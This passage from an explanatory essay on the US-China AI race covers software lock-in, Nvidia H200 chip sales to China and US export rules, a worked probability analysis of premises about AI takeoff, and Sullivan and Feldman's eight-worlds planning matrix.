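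Bun was an unusually good candidate. Its tests make more than a million checks and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so Claude could tell when the new version behaved like the old one. Few hospitals have tests this extensive for their patient record systems. According to Orosz, such a project also needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and an employer willing to pay without knowing whether it will work. Sumner's employer is Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and sells the model he used. Even with Bun's tests, the translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team later fixed. In one case, a line looked almost the same in both languages, but Rust left it out of the released program.

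The people who used Bun also didn't have to change anything, whereas the hospital group in the earlier example faced $10 million in retraining and penalties on top of $20 million in programming. If AI cut the programming cost to a third, switching would still cost almost $17 million. A supplier that saved the group $5 million a year would need more than three years to offset that cost.

How much lock-in remains depends on what the customer has to replace. Changing the model behind a chatbot might take an afternoon, and translating a well-tested program might take weeks. Contracts, training, chips, cables and data centres can take years to replace. Model use, which Krishnan wants to count, may be the easiest kind of market share to lose.

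If customers can switch providers easily, a leader with much better AI could win them quickly, which supports the argument that market share is irrelevant. But the leader could also lose them quickly if its advantage faded.

### A chip sold to China

When an American company sells a chip to China, it adds to both American market share and Chinese compute. People who measure the race by market share therefore have a reason to support the sale, while people who measure it by who has the best system have a reason to oppose it.

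In May 2025, Mowshowitz wrote about a related dispute over President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited sales of advanced chips to many countries. Sacks wanted to abolish the rule because it ran to almost 200 pages and hindered even close partners. Mowshowitz agreed that it had treated some allies too harshly, but he expected chips sold to places such as Malaysia to end up being used for China's benefit. He thought Sacks was treating the race as a contest for Nvidia's market share, when what mattered was who would have the compute on the way to superintelligence.

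Mowshowitz also made an economic argument about direct sales. Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes, so each chip sold to China is one fewer for American or allied customers. The sale moves compute to China without earning Nvidia much more. He also thought China was already pushing its own chipmakers as hard as it dared, so American sales would not make it stop.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, took the opposite view. He said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He also argued that keeping American chipmakers out could help their Chinese competitors. Most AI developers program Nvidia's chips with CUDA, Nvidia's own software. If Chinese developers use Huawei's chips instead, they will build tools for those chips, which could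 later help Huawei sell abroad.

As a compromise, Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip that is now two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the rule that followed in January. The Commerce Department reviews each application, and an independent US laboratory tests the chips. China can receive at most half as many chips as American customers do, and the US government collects a 25 percent tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, said such sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

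The reviews did not reassure everyone. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* reports that the department approved a buyer whose listed address was an empty building. Corporate records linked the buyer's owners to an investment firm under American restrictions.

Beijing then kept out most of Nvidia's H200 chips. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By the time ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under case-by-case import licences, Chinese chips had taken over much of the home market, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026).

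By November, about 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That is three times the number of advanced chips Huawei reportedly made in 2025. But Nvidia's sales of this family of chips to China came to only $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. That would be $4,000 per chip for 600,000 chips, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the reported number is too high.

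On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, although American policy still allowed the sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason. The halt may not be permanent. Trump suggested around the time of the Shenzhen summit that Nvidia might sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

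The US government had meanwhile also restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than a set amount of computing power, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H200s. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, though American companies that meet reporting requirements are exempt.

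In announcing the rule, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security said it wants American technology to be adopted worldwide and protected against misuse (BIS (2026)). A Brazilian cloud company might see a conflict between those aims. It would have to check who owns its customers and might need American permission to take on a new one, even for chips it had already installed. If Huawei had chips to spare, it could offer them to the company with fewer conditions.

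Nvidia's results support Mowshowitz's economic argument. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the new rules might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the rules would not affect total revenue because so many other customers were waiting (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)). Kress had an interest in reassuring investors, and the argument would fail if chips stopped being scarce.

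Beijing's import limits also weaken Huang's case, because China will not become dependent on American chips if its government refuses to let them in. American controls may have led Beijing to avoid relying on Nvidia, as Huang's supporters could argue, but selling chips now would not restore Beijing's trust.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about timing. If takeoff began in 2028, an H200 that reached a Chinese laboratory in 2026 could help run automated researchers. If it began in 2036, the chip would probably be obsolete, leaving only the software and habits that developers had built around it. Those would be worth less if AI could move programs from CUDA to Huawei's chips as cheaply as it translated Bun. Someone who expects takeoff soon should therefore oppose the sale, while someone who expects it much later has a better reason to support it, but only if the habits last.

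### Four uncertain premises

Suppose someone takes premise 5 for granted and gives the other four premises chances of 60, 50, 50 and 60 percent. The argument then has a 9 percent chance of being right (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.09). These numbers are illustrative, but most people who multiplied their own would probably get a fairly low result too.

Multiplying the chances is correct only if each one is estimated assuming the earlier premises are true. People often forget this. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages to winning the Republican nomination, gave Donald Trump about an even chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 percent, but Trump won. A candidate who survives the early stages can often survive the later ones.

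The premises about AI may be linked in the same way. If better software alone can keep AI progress accelerating, the leader needs fewer new chips, its suppliers have less power over it, and its rivals have less time to respond. The table shows two equally likely cases, which average to the same four probabilities as before.

| | Software is enough | Progress needs many more chips | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
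| Progress speeds up sharply | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| The lead lasts | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Capability becomes power | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Nobody can stop the leader | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| All four | 52% | 0.4% | 26% |

The chance that all four premises are true is now 26 percent, almost three times as high as before. Links between premises can also lower this chance. A leader that keeps its best models secret may extend its lead, but it may also annoy the allies who supply its chips, and a longer lead gives its rival more reason to attack.

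The best decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability that all four premises are true. Suppose a government can either keep a large number of chips for its own laboratories or sell them to foreign customers. It values those customers at 5 points if any of the premises is false, and it values coming first at 1,000 points if all four are true. Each is worth nothing otherwise. If the chance that all four are true is 9 percent, the government should keep the chips only if doing so raises its chance of coming first by at least about 5 percentage points. If the chance is 26 percent, an increase of about 1.4 percentage points is enough.

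A government can therefore think the argument is probably wrong and still put its laboratories first. But this reasoning would justify almost any sacrifice if the government valued coming first highly enough. When it estimates that value, it should also account for what could go wrong, such as losing control of the AI or provoking an attack. Coming first might be worth nothing if it were as likely to end in catastrophe as in victory.

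### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman suggest a way to plan without settling on one forecast. They ask three questions. Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", eventually hitting limits and being much better at some tasks than others? Is it hard or easy to catch up with a breakthrough? Is China racing for the frontier, or does it plan to copy American advances and sell them cheaply? Two answers to each question give eight possible worlds.

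| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Role of spreading American AI abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Less important than reaching and securing the frontier |
| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Selective, mainly for allies and partners |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Less important than defence, unless China has good chips of its own |
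| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | An important contest with cheap Chinese exports |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Urgent, to build habits before Chinese products do |
| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Safety matters more than speed |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | A central part of foreign policy |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | The main contest, as with 5G |

World 1 is closest to the argument that market share is irrelevant. Sullivan and Feldman say the United States might need a new Manhattan Project in that world. They treat a lead that nobody can ever close as an extreme version of World 1, not as their starting assumption. Superintelligence is also possible in World 4, but market share matters there because others can copy it. China could sell cheap versions of American breakthroughs around the world and combine them with its robots.

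The matrix's questions about superintelligence and catching up correspond roughly to premises 1 and 2, but it has no separate question about whether capability turns into power or whether others can stop the leader. If China's nuclear weapons still deterred the United States in World 1, the two countries might keep competing for customers for decades.

One world can also turn into another. Chip controls can make catching up harder, and Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost at once if the United States reached superintelligence. They advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then guard against the worst of the others. Intelligence agencies should watch for signs that a different world is becoming more likely, such as rivals copying new models faster.

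They also recommend asking which policies would work in several worlds and which a government could reverse. Selling AI services to allies from American data centres does well on both counts, since the seller keeps the chips and can redirect them to research. Selling chips to China does worse, because Washington cannot take them back. Refusing to sell is easier to reverse, but by then Chinese developers might be used to Huawei's chips. If AI makes it cheap to move software between chips, Nvidia could win many of them back, if Beijing allowed it. Otherwise, the United States could lose those customers for decades.
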